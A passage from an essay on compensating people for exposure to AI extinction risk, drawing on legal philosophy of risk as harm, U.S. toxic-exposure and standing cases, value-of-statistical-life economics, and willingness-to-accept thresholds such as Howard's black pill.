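Treating risk as a harm in itself can also lead to double counting. Suppose Ann faces a 50% chance of electrocution and Ben a 25% chance, and both are electrocuted. If electrocution is 100 units of harm and a risk of it is harmful in proportion to its probability, Ann has suffered 150 units and Ben 125, although their injuries are identical. Finkelstein's solution is that the harm of the injury includes the harm of the risk, so both suffer 100. Bowen replies that the electrocution itself then makes Ann only 50 units worse off and Ben 75, which is odd. Finkelstein's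 solution is still quite sensible as a rule for payments, because a court could subtract what Ann had already received for the risk from her damages for the injury. This would not arise after human extinction, since there would be no court to award damages.

### Hidden traps

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, gives a different reason why exposure to risk can be a loss in itself. He thinks people need a range of worthwhile options to run their own lives, and that imposing a risk narrows that range. If you hide a trap in a field, for example, you take away the option of stepping there safely, even if nobody ever steps on it. On this view, a walker who crosses the field without noticing the trap has still lost something, so the view can also cover people who never learn of a danger.

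This view works less well for the housemate, who was asleep and wasn't choosing anything, and who woke up with all the options she had before. Bowen argues that the woman with the revolver risked taking away all of the housemate's future choices but didn't take any. Babies are another difficulty, because they don't yet run their own lives, but playing Russian roulette with a baby is surely no better than playing it with an adult.

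The trap analogy fits AI poorly. A trap closes off one place and leaves the rest of the field safe, whereas extinction would kill the farmer whether he planted maize or beans. The trap would also have hurt anyone who stepped on it, but if the superintelligence was safe all along, it would not have killed the farmer whatever he chose. Oberdiek could answer that every option was worse while the danger lasted, but then the loss is again the chance of death, not a missing option.

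Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian who doesn't notice. He examines Finkelstein's and Oberdiek's views, among others, and concludes that a risk alone can't interfere with the pedestrian's interests in the way a harm must. Rowe still thinks the driver may have wronged the pedestrian.

### A wrong without a loss

Bowen also thinks the woman with the revolver violated her housemate's rights without harming her. He compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but the second easily could have. He suggests that people have a right against others leaving their well-being so precarious.

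If he is right, a developer could owe the farmer something even though the farmer lost nothing. Suppose a man parks in your driveway for a month while you are abroad. You didn't need the space and he left no mark, but a court can still make him pay a reasonable fee for using it. Unlike Soares's comparison with theft, a comparison with trespass would not require a loss. David McCarthy has suggested that we can understand compensation in general as holding people liable for the risks they impose. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this idea against the charge that it conflicts with negligence law.

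### What courts have paid for

In November 1978, the health board in Jackson Township, New Jersey, told residents near the town's landfill to stop drinking their well water. Chemicals from the landfill, including four known to cause cancer, had seeped into the wells, and people had been drinking the contaminated water for up to six years. The residents went without running water for 20 months. The town delivered water in barrels weighing more than 100 pounds, which families often had to move into a garage or the house themselves. When 339 of the residents sued, none sought damages for an existing illness.

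In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, a jury awarded the plaintiffs about $2.1 million for distress, $5.4 million for disruption to their lives and $8.2 million for yearly medical checkups. In 1987, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award for disruption and restored the money for checkups, which a lower court had struck out. It refused the money for distress because a state law protects public bodies from claims for pain and suffering.

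The residents also wanted damages for their added risk of disease. The court agreed that this risk was an injury under the state law but refused to award damages for it. The residents' own expert couldn't say how large the risk was, so a jury would have had to guess. Checkups, by contrast, had a known price, and a doctor could reasonably order them even if cancer was only slightly more likely than usual.

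The court also worried about windfalls. Suppose 100 people each face a 5% chance of a cancer that would do $1 million of harm. If a court awarded each of them $50,000 now, the five who fell ill would receive far too little, and the other 95 would keep money for an illness they never had. If the court waited, it could award the same $5 million to the five who fell ill and compensate them in full. This is a good reason to delay payment in cancer cases, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody could be paid afterward.

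Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court was stricter about compensating fear in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day for three years. His experts estimated his added risk of death at 1% to 5%, and the railroad admitted negligence. He sought damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of checkups, which was $950 a year for 36 years. The Court ruled that he could recover nothing for fear unless he developed symptoms, and that he had no right to a lump sum for checkups. It left open whether a more limited remedy for checkups might be allowed.

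The justices doubted that a jury could tell real fear from exaggeration. Buckley had continued to smoke, and had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred. The justices also worried about the number of possible claims, because one study estimated that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. That worry would surely be greater for catastrophic AI risk, where eight billion people could have a claim.

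State courts disagree about whether people can claim for exposure before they fall ill. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, Texas and Georgia courts relied on Buckley's case to reject claims for fear, and Alabama's highest court relied on it to reject a claim for monitoring. West Virginia allows claims for the cost of monitoring, but its Supreme Court of Appeals requires people to show that they were significantly exposed "relative to the general population". Nobody could show this for extinction risk, because the general population is exposed too.

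In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals after comparing only their first and last names. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the agency had sent misleading reports about them to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their files. The majority compared them to a woman driving home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely. The majority also noted that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their supposed injury when the check arrived, as the Kenyan farmer would.

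The reasoning in the driver example depends on a later lawsuit being possible, because the woman can safely wait to sue only if courts still exist after the crash. The majority accepted that people may ask a judge to stop a danger in advance if it is sufficiently imminent and substantial. American law therefore gives someone who fears extinction a better basis for suing to stop the developer than for suing it for money, though proving that the danger is imminent would be very hard.

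The Court did not decide whether fear of a known danger could support a claim for damages. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that a former employee could sue after hackers stole her personal data and posted it online, because the danger of identity theft had caused her distress and made her spend time and money protecting herself. But in *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023), New Hampshire's highest court refused to make a factory pay for medical monitoring of people who had been exposed to an industrial chemical but had no physical injury.

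### Damages or a price

Perry's objection doesn't apply to fear and changed plans, since a year of bad sleep is just as bad after the danger passes. But these losses can't justify paying everyone. As with Nozick's argument from fear, the farmer would be owed nothing, and neither would a baby, because neither has suffered them. Payments for fear would also reward people for exaggerating how afraid they were.

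Precautions are easier to prove because people can produce receipts, but few precautions against extinction are worth buying, and there is no equivalent of the yearly checkup. When people claim for changed plans, the change itself may have been unreasonable. A 10% chance of dying before retirement makes a pension worth about a tenth less, so someone who stopped saving entirely would have overreacted, and the developer could fairly refuse to cover the whole loss. The nurse who turned down medical school would face the same objection.

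The chance of death is the only one of the three that everyone shares, and the one that philosophers and courts are most reluctant to call a loss. A payment for it is easier to defend as a price than as compensation for a loss. An insurer that covers a house loses nothing in a year without a fire, yet nobody calls the premium a windfall or asks for it back. The farmer is in a similar position, because he will bear the loss if things go badly and can keep the money if they don't. Perry could accept this without conceding that risk is a harm. But the insurer agreed to the deal. If the developer never asked the farmer, the payment is more like the parking fee, which is owed because someone used another person's property without permission.

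A better estimate of the danger from AI would remove what was the main obstacle in the New Jersey case, especially if the estimate came from a developer's own records. But it wouldn't settle whether a person who came through unharmed had lost anything. That depends on whether a risk can make someone's life worse even if it never causes harm, which we can't learn from any discovery about AI.

A government may not need to decide whether exposure to risk is a loss in itself. The *TransUnion* ruling prevents Congress from letting people sue for damages in federal court if they have suffered no concrete harm. But the ruling is about who may sue, so it wouldn't stop Congress from charging developers for the risk and sending everyone a share of the money.

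## Pricing exposure with the value of a statistical life

If Congress charged developers and sent everyone a share, it would have to decide how large each share should be. Governments already put a price on small risks of death, and much of their evidence comes from hazard pay like the bridge painter's. The arithmetic is the same as for the tunnel workers. If 10,000 people each earn $1,000 more for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death this year, together they earn $10 million more for one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

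The name is misleading, because none of the workers has agreed to die for $10 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), warns that a VSL is not the amount anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed quoting the price of a one-in-a-million chance of death instead, which sounds less like the price of a life. At a VSL of $10 million, that price is $10.

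### Getting the figure from wages

Economists can't watch one person do the same job with and without the danger, so they compare thousands of workers in different jobs. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe the usual method, which Viscusi did much to develop. Researchers fit an equation of this form:

ln(wage) = *a* + *b* × risk + effects of education, experience and so on

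The risk is the yearly number of deaths per 100,000 workers in that kind of job, and *b* is roughly the fraction by which pay rises with each extra death per 100,000 workers. If *b* is 0.002 and the average worker earns $50,000 a year, each extra death goes with $100 more in yearly pay per worker. Multiplying by 100,000 workers gives a VSL of $10 million.

The better American studies use a government census of fatal injuries at work, which lets researchers estimate the risk separately for 720 combinations of industry and occupation. Occupation matters because a clerk at a mining company is in very little danger, even though mining is one of the deadliest industries. The average private-sector job has a risk of about 1 in 25,000 a year, so at a VSL of $10 million the average worker earns about $400 extra a year for the danger.

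Kniesner and Viscusi summarize 1,025 estimates from 68 articles. The American estimates that use the census have a median of $11.1 million, and the middle half range from $7.2 million to $16.8 million. At least 5% of all the estimates are negative, which would mean that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones.

Some economists doubt that the wage premium exists. The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* argues that the studies leave out features of industries and employers that also affect pay. Oil companies, for instance, might pay everyone well because they are profitable, so a researcher comparing oil workers with shop assistants could mistake the industry's high pay for a reward for danger. *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Dorman and Hagstrom, 1998) added industry variables to American data from 1982, and the measured premium changed dramatically. Its strongest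 finding was that non-union workers in dangerous jobs probably earned less than similar workers in safer jobs.

The institute adds that workers often don't know how dangerous their jobs are, and that employers have a reason not to tell them. The studies also leave out fatal diseases, which kill an estimated 26,000 to 72,000 American workers a year, compared with about 5,000 killed by injuries. Kniesner and Viscusi reply that workers' beliefs match the injury figures fairly well, and that a risk can affect wages even if some workers don't understand it. Their reply is more convincing for injuries such as falls from bridges than for a cancer that appears 30 years later.

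Other errors make the premium look too small. Skilled people tend to earn more and also choose safer jobs, so simply comparing wages across jobs hides some of the extra pay for danger. Researchers try to correct for this by following the same people from job to job. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, studied all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010 and found that common versions of this method made the underestimate worse. One likely reason is that people often change jobs to join a better employer that is both safer and higher-paying. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, says such estimates have faced "persistent credibility challenges". The debate continued in January 2026 with the blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*.

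Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from outside the workplace differ widely. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study of car prices after the introduction of airbags, which found a VSL of $10.5 million in 2015 dollars. Another study compared the time drivers saved under higher speed limits with the extra deaths, and found a VSL of $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. In today's money, the airbag estimate implies a price of about $140,000 for a 1% risk of death, and the speed limit estimate implies about $30,000.

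### The figures American agencies use

Most agencies have settled near the top of that range. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or close to $12 million now.

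Agencies use these figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If a new rule for trucks would prevent ten deaths a year, the Department of Transportation can count $142 million in annual benefits and compare that with what truckers would have to spend each year. Drivers don't receive this money, whether a rule lowers their risk or is rejected because it costs too much.

### What Charles Jones calculated for AI

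Jones, who had earlier studied how much extinction risk growth could justify, has since applied the VSL directly to AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a VSL of $10 million. Avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to the average American. This is more than the United States produces per person in a year, about $86,000. The value can exceed a year's output because avoiding the risk protects perhaps 40 more years of life.

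Jones then asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. In his baseline, a 1% risk comes after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP (the value of everything the country produces) removes half of the removable part, so spending *G* years' worth of GDP leaves a risk of 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)<sup>*G*</sup>. Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Jones calculates that this means spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

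Changing one assumption at a time moves the best amount to spend from as low as 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to as high as 29.5%, if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, and the average was 8.1%. The best amount was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or the money did little good. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to an interview with Jones by Gilson (2026). Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

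The baseline answer doesn't seem to fit Jones's own value of life, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $136,000 a person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count one year of lost consumption, although people would give it up for ten. If it counted all ten years, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero. With a 10% risk instead of 1%, the corrected calculation gives 15.8% again.

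So the case for spending a large part of GDP is good if Evan Hubinger's forecast is right, but much weaker if the risk is 1%. A smaller budget could still be worthwhile. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the danger, but the first few billion dollars of safety research might achieve far more than that implies. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of distant generations.

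None of this changes the $100,000, which is the part of Jones's work that matters for compensation. He calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk, not how much to pay the people who bear it, and one amount can rise while the other falls. When only a fifth of the risk is removable, his model recommends spending less because the money achieves less. But the remaining risk is then 0.93% instead of 0.67%, so a payment for it would rise from $67,000 to $93,000. If the risk is only 0.1%, his model recommends spending nothing, but each American would still bear a risk valued at $10,000 using the same VSL.

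The $100,000 is also an estimate of what people would pay to avoid the risk. Kniesner and Viscusi report that workers want about as much money to accept a small increase in risk as they would give up for a small decrease, but people may demand far more to accept a large risk.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Studies of wages suggest that the VSL rises and then falls over a person's life, much as spending does. Agencies mostly ignore this and use one figure for everyone. EPA faced an outcry in 2003 after it used a lower value for people over 65. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for children, to $26 million, in some of its calculations. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, objecting in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the evidence came from only four studies, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value assigned to a person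 would have halved on their 18th birthday.

An alternative is to price the years people stand to lose. The Department of Health and Human Services divides its $14.1 million value of a statistical life by the years a 40-year-old can expect to live, discounting future years at 3% a year, and gets $611,000 per year. On that basis, the payment for a 1% risk would be about $178,000 for a child with 70 years left, $141,000 for the 40-year-old and $48,000 for an 80-year-old with nine years left. Because of the discounting, the child gets less than four times as much as the 80-year-old, despite having almost eight times as long to live.

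Income makes a much bigger difference. Economists describe its effect with an elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, someone with half the income has half the VSL, and if it is 0.5, they have about 71% of it. To estimate a VSL for a poorer country, researchers can use

VSL<sub>poor</sub> = VSL<sub>rich</sub> × (income<sub>poor</sub> / income<sub>rich</sub>)<sup>*e*</sup>

where *e* is the elasticity. Suppose output per person is $86,000 in the United States and $2,000 in the Kenyan farmer's country. With an elasticity of 1, the farmer's VSL is about $233,000, and the payment for a 1% risk is $2,300 instead of $100,000. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise his payment to about $15,000, and one of 1.5 would lower it to about $350.

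Published estimates cover that whole range. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a large review that found income elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and 1.0 elsewhere, so 1 is the most natural choice for Kenya. They think studies that measure the VSL directly in other countries are unreliable, because researchers tend to treat the American results as normal and may never publish a figure that looks too low.

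The farmer's price is lower because he has less money to trade for safety, not because he minds dying less. At an elasticity of 1, he and the American would each receive about 14 months' income. The EPA uses the same VSL for rich and poor Americans. A developer that followed this practice worldwide would pay the farmer $100,000, or 50 years' income.

### From a chosen risk to an imposed one

Workers who take dangerous jobs are often the people who mind danger least. Suppose a company needs ten bridge painters from a town with 100. Ten of them would accept $1,000 for the risk, and the other 90 would want $3,000. The company hires the first ten, so the wage data show a price of $1,000, although the average price among all 100 is $2,800. AI would endanger all 100 painters, and none of them could opt out. A VSL estimated from wages is therefore probably too low for a risk that everyone has to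 bear.

COVID-19 added a new danger to jobs people already had. In a survey published by the Economic Policy Institute, only 29.5% of people who still went to a workplace had received any hazard pay, even counting one-time bonuses. Real wages did rise in those years, but according to *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk?*, there had been little research on how much of the rise was payment for the danger. If employers could add a risk without paying for it, wages may not reflect what workers would have demanded to accept it.

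The danger from AI may also be far larger than anything in the wage data. A 1% chance of death over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is 25 times the risk in an average job and more than four times the risk in farming, forestry and fishing, though it is still about as large as the biggest changes in risk that EPA's rules deal with. Hubinger's forecast is ten times higher. A VSL is based on what people accept for small risks, so it would probably far understate what they would demand for one that large.

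The size of the risk from AI is also disputed. Part of Jones's evidence of danger is a survey of AI researchers. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, warns that overconfidence and the wording of the questions could have distorted the answers, and quotes a critic who blames an organized campaign to spread alarm about AI. These are fair reasons to distrust any exact number, but they don't show that the true risk is lower.

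### How the price follows the forecast

The table gives the payment per person at different risks, using a VSL of $10 million for the American and $233,000 for the farmer. The payments rise in proportion to the risk, which almost certainly makes those for the largest risks too small.

| Chance of extinction | American | Farmer | Years of income for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $230 | 0.12 |
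| 0.38% | $38,000 | $880 | 0.44 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $2,300 | 1.2 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $11,600 | 5.8 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $23,300 | 11.6 |

Using the current $14.1 million value of a statistical life would raise the American's payments by 41%. The choice of forecast has a far larger effect, changing the price a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows.

The 0.38% row uses the superforecasters' estimate from Scott Alexander's calculation. His total of $2 quadrillion for the world comes to $250,000 for each of eight billion people, which is close to the farmer's VSL and a fortieth of the American's. Alexander worried that his total was far too low. It clearly is for Americans, but for people as poor as the farmer, his method and the VSL give almost the same payment.

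We can still set a price when experts disagree about the risk. If half of them say 0.1% and half say 10%, and we trust them equally, the average is 5.05% and an American's payment is $505,000. Lashkari points out that people may dislike both the danger and not knowing the odds. Someone who judged every gamble by the worst plausible forecast, here 10%, would want $1 million.

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying it wasn't confident enough in the estimates. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that the agency still counts costs to industry, which are also uncertain. An analysis that adds up only the costs in effect values the health benefits at zero. A government that declined to price the danger from AI because forecasters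 disagree would likewise be valuing it at zero, which is lower than nearly all of their forecasts imply.

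## What people must be paid to accept a risk, and when no sum is enough

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a 10% chance of death is worth $1 million. Many people would refuse to take that risk for $1 million, and some would refuse it for any sum.

### Who holds the right to safety

Suppose a company wants to store explosives next to your house. If you have a right not to be endangered, the company must find out the least you would accept to put up with them, your willingness to accept (WTA). If the company has a right to store them there, you must decide the most you would pay to keep them away, your willingness to pay (WTP). Your WTP is limited by the money you have or can borrow, but nothing limits your WTA. A farmer with $3,000 in savings can offer little more than that to keep a danger away, but he may refuse to allow the same danger for $100,000.

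People who want AI developers to pay in advance assume that everyone starts with a right to safety, so they would base the payment on willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take in exchange for bearing the risk. If developers instead had the right to impose the risk, the people exposed to it would have to pay them to stop.

Government agencies usually measure WTP and assume that WTA is about the same. *Gain and loss domains and the choice of welfare measure* argues that this can seriously mislead, and that WTA may be the better measure even for some improvements, such as lower accident rates, because they undo a loss.

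The choice between WTA and WTP can also decide whether a project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Suppose the explosives are worth $50,000 to the company, and you would need $100,000 to accept them (your WTA) but could pay only $30,000 to stop them (your WTP). Storing the explosives fails the test because the company can't afford to compensate you, and banning them fails too because you can't afford to compensate the company. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP-WTA Disparity for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, points out that such conflicts become more likely as the gap between WTA and WTP grows.

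### How large the gap is

In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for (their willingness to accept, or WTA), then ask other people what they would pay for it (their willingness to pay, or WTP). *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies of this kind, on goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. WTA averaged 7.2 times WTP, but a few very large ratios pulled that average up, and the median was 2.6. The ratio averaged 2.9 for ordinary private goods and 10.1 for health and safety.

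These averages leave out some of the people who objected most, because some of the studies dropped anyone who said they would never accept the trade. Horowitz and McConnell also excluded a national survey about safety because 81% of its respondents had said this. Most of those people presumably cross busy roads to save a few minutes, so many were probably rejecting the idea of taking money for danger. But the exclusions also removed anyone who would truly refuse any sum.

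*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a smaller gap, with an average ratio of about 3.3 overall and 5.1 for health and safety. It used a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few huge ratios. The gap was also smaller in newer studies and when people had experience valuing the good in real markets or repeated trials. Nobody has experience of being paid to accept a risk of extinction, so the larger ratios may be a better guide to how much people would ask for.

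Wage data, by contrast, show no clear gap between WTA and WTP. *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2014) examines American men who changed jobs between 1993 and 2001. Taking a more dangerous job for higher pay gives evidence of a man's WTA, and taking a pay cut for a safer job gives evidence of his WTP. The paper's main estimates of the VSL were $7.7 million and $8.3 million in 2001 dollars, with no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of move. If WTA had been seven times WTP, a VSL of $7 million from moves to more dangerous jobs would have implied a VSL of only $1 million from moves to safer ones.

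This is good evidence about small risks that people choose. A worker who moved to a riskier job may have received a bigger raise than he needed, and one who moved to a safer job may have been willing to take a bigger pay cut than he did. Both effects should make the gap between WTA and WTP look larger than it is, yet Kniesner and colleagues still found none. However, as with the bridge painters, the people who would demand the most money don't appear in the data. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* also criticizes wage studies, and if such criticism is right, we can learn little about either WTA or WTP from the lack of a gap.

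### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Loss aversion probably explains part of the gap. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) describes a meta-analysis in which people weighed a loss about 1.96 times as heavily as an equal gain. If the mug's owner feels its loss this strongly, WTA should be about twice WTP. If buyers also feel the money they spend as a loss, the two effects multiply and the ratio is about 3.8. Loss aversion of this size is enough to explain the gap for mugs, but not the average ratio of 5 or 10 for health and safety.

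Goods also differ in how easily money can replace them. Someone who sells a mug can buy another, so she has little reason to ask for much more than the shop price, but money can't replace a life. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that WTA can be many times WTP for a good with few substitutes, even if people aren't loss averse. This fits Horowitz and McConnell's finding that the ratio of WTA to WTP was higher for goods less like those people buy in shops.

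The surveys may also be at fault. The economist Jerry Hausman, whose criticisms the OECD has summarized, thinks respondents "invent their answers on the fly". There is good reason to suspect this for tiny risks. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review of 405 VSL studies, fewer than 20% of which found that people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. But hypothetical questions can't be the whole explanation, because Horowitz and McConnell found that experiments with real money didn't produce significantly smaller gaps.

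The right payment depends on the reason for the gap. If people misunderstood the question, a developer shouldn't have to pay seven times as much because of it. If money is a poor substitute for safety, only the higher price leaves them no worse off. Loss aversion is harder to judge. A buyer who needs someone's consent has to pay that person's price whatever the reason for it, but an official setting a price for everybody might reasonably ignore a feeling that will soon fade.

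### The risk above which no sum is enough

Standard economic theory predicts almost no gap for tiny risks, but a growing one as the risk rises, until no payment is enough. The risk at which this happens is the threshold risk. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, describe the usual model, in which a person's expected well-being is

(1 − *p*) × *u*(alive) + *p* × *u*(dead)

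where *p* is the chance of death. Suppose that money is worth nothing to people after they die, and set *u*(dead) to zero. This is unrealistic for a bridge painter with children, who would want them to inherit his hazard pay. It is much more realistic for extinction, which leaves no heirs.

Let *W* be a person's lifetime wealth as a multiple of what they have now, so that *W* is 1 today. If their risk aversion is a constant *g* above 1, their well-being while alive is

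*u*(*W*) = *K* − *W*<sup>1−*g*</sup> / (*g* − 1)

The last term shrinks towards zero as *W* grows, so well-being approaches *K* but never reaches it. *K* also reflects everything apart from money that makes life worth living. Some early models based the value of life on consumption alone. In *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, Linnerooth (1975) noted that one of them valued the average Canadian life in 1961 at only $91,000. If extra income never lost its value, such a model would also imply that people are indifferent between a coin toss for $60,000 or $20,000 a year and a coin toss for $80,000 a year or death.

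We can find *K* from the VSL, which is the well-being a person would lose by dying divided by the well-being an extra dollar brings. With wealth measured this way, today's well-being equals *v*, the VSL divided by lifetime wealth. Setting *u*(1) equal to *v* gives *K* = *v* + 1/(*g* − 1).

A payment of *x* times lifetime wealth is just enough if

(1 − *p*) × *u*(1 + *x*) = *v*

Even unlimited money can't raise the left side to (1 − *p*) × *K*. If that is no more than *v*, no payment is enough. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

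*p* = 1 / (1 + (*g* − 1)*v*)

Consider an American who expects to spend $56,000 a year for another 40 years, or $2.24 million in all. A VSL of about $10 million is 4.5 times that, so *v* is 4.5. If *g* is 2, *K* is 5.5, and this person already has 82% of the well-being that unlimited money could bring. No payment can make up for more than an 18% chance of death. For a 10% risk, the payment has to double their wealth. If they live, their well-being then rises from 4.5 to 5, and a 90% chance of 5 averages out to the 4.5 they started with.

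The table gives the payment for different levels of risk aversion. The last column shows the most the same person would pay to remove the risk if *g* is 2.

| Chance of death | WTA, log utility (*g* = 1) | WTA, *g* = 2 | WTA, *g* = 3 | WTP, *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $104,000 | $107,000 | $109,000 | $96,000 |
| 5% | $599,000 | $695,000 | $848,000 | $411,000 |
| 10% | $1.45 million | $2.24 million | No sum | $695,000 |
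| 15% | $2.72 million | $8.64 million | No sum | $903,000 |
| 20% | $4.66 million | No sum | No sum | $1.06 million |

For a 1% risk of death, multiplying the risk by the VSL gives almost the right payment, and the person's risk aversion hardly matters. The payment for a 10% risk depends heavily on risk aversion. If *g* is 3, the threshold above which no sum is enough is exactly 10%. With log utility, more money can raise well-being without limit, so there is no threshold, but the payment for a 50% chance of death would be about $200 million.

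When *g* is 2, WTA is 1.1 times WTP for a 1% risk and 3.2 times WTP for a 10% risk. Ordinary jobs carry risks far below 1%, so wage studies that find no gap between WTA and WTP fit the theory well. They can't show that the two would also match for a risk as large as the one Evan Hubinger forecasts.

The formula becomes unreliable far from the wealth we start with. For *g* = 2, it implies that anyone with less than about $407,000 to spend over their whole life would be no worse off dead. The farmer in Kenya has $80,000 ($2,000 a year for 40 years), and he would clearly rather live, so we need to calculate *v* separately for him. With a VSL of $233,000, his *v* is 2.9, which gives him a threshold of 26% and a payment of about $38,000 for a 10% risk. If the formula fails this badly for poor people, it may also fail for extremely rich people, which could make the threshold wrong because it depends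 on how much they enjoy their money.

### Howard's black pill

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, had earlier reached a similar result. In *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (Howard 1980), he imagined offering someone money to swallow a black pill that might kill them instantly and painlessly. In his example, a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year would want $243 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which makes his VSL $2.43 million. The sum he wants rises in proportion to the risk until about 1%, then faster, and no sum is enough above 10.3%. He would therefore refuse to play Russian roulette for any amount, whereas the American in the table, with *g* at 2, would play for about $20 million.

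A white pill removes a danger that the man already faces. He could pay at most $363,000 for it, however likely he was to die, because that is what his future spending is worth today. Howard concluded that a person can, without contradiction, refuse every offer for his life and still have a limit on what he can spend to save it.

Everyone in Howard's model has a threshold because his formula limits how much well-being money can add, so his result is not independent evidence that real people have one. The 10.3% threshold depends on how the man feels about gambling with money. Howard assumed that the man would accept an even chance of spending either $17,000 or $26,000 a year in place of his certain $20,000. The threshold also depends on the chance that he will die young anyway. If he were sure to live out his expected 46 years, he would have more to lose, and the same formula would put his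 threshold at 3.6%.

Howard also assumed that the man would spend every payment on a fairly priced annuity, which pays a fixed income for life. *A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* (2022) lets people save, borrow, and adjust their spending as their health and income change. This flexibility could change the price of a smaller risk, but not the 10.3% limit, because unlimited money would buy an unlimited annuity.

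However, the timing of the danger can change the limit. A black pill acts at once, whereas someone paid for a future danger can spend some of the money first. If the American in the table knew that AI couldn't kill anyone for the next ten years, a quarter of their remaining 40 years would be safe, and unlimited money would improve those years whatever happened afterwards. With *g* at 2, the threshold would rise from 18% to about 24%. An 80-year-old who expects to live nine more years would probably need very little money.

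Howard proposed a legal rule based on these prices. If the price of a risk to one person exceeded a thousandth of average yearly income, that person could ask a court to stop the activity. The company could then proceed only by making the activity safer or by buying that person's permission at whatever price they asked. With average income at $86,000 and a VSL of $10 million, the rule would cover any chance of death above about 9 in a million. Nearly everyone who gives a probability of extinction from AI puts it far above that. Howard expected companies to deal with holdouts by buying options on several possible sites and building where everyone had agreed, but this wouldn't work for a project that endangers the whole planet wherever it is built.

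He also thought that someone who had sold permission for a very large risk should be free to change their mind, though they would owe whatever damages the contract specified. A developer would therefore need people to keep agreeing until the danger had passed.

### When several developers add to the danger

The price of extra risk rises with the risk a person already faces. Someone who will probably die anyway has less reason to save money, which economists call the "dead-anyway effect". In an example from Herrera-Araujo and colleagues, a Russian roulette player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, although each change removes one chance in six of dying.

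This would make it hard to divide the bill among AI companies. Suppose one developer creates a 5% chance of extinction and three others each raise the total by another five percentage points. For the American in the table with *g* at 2, the first developer would have to pay $695,000, the second about $1.5 million and the third $6.4 million. No payment from the fourth would be enough, because the total risk would be 20%, above the 18% limit. Each company would insist that it came first. Charging them equally would avoid that argument, but if the fourth developer went ahead, no payment could fully compensate the person, however the companies divided it.

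### What evidence would fix the threshold

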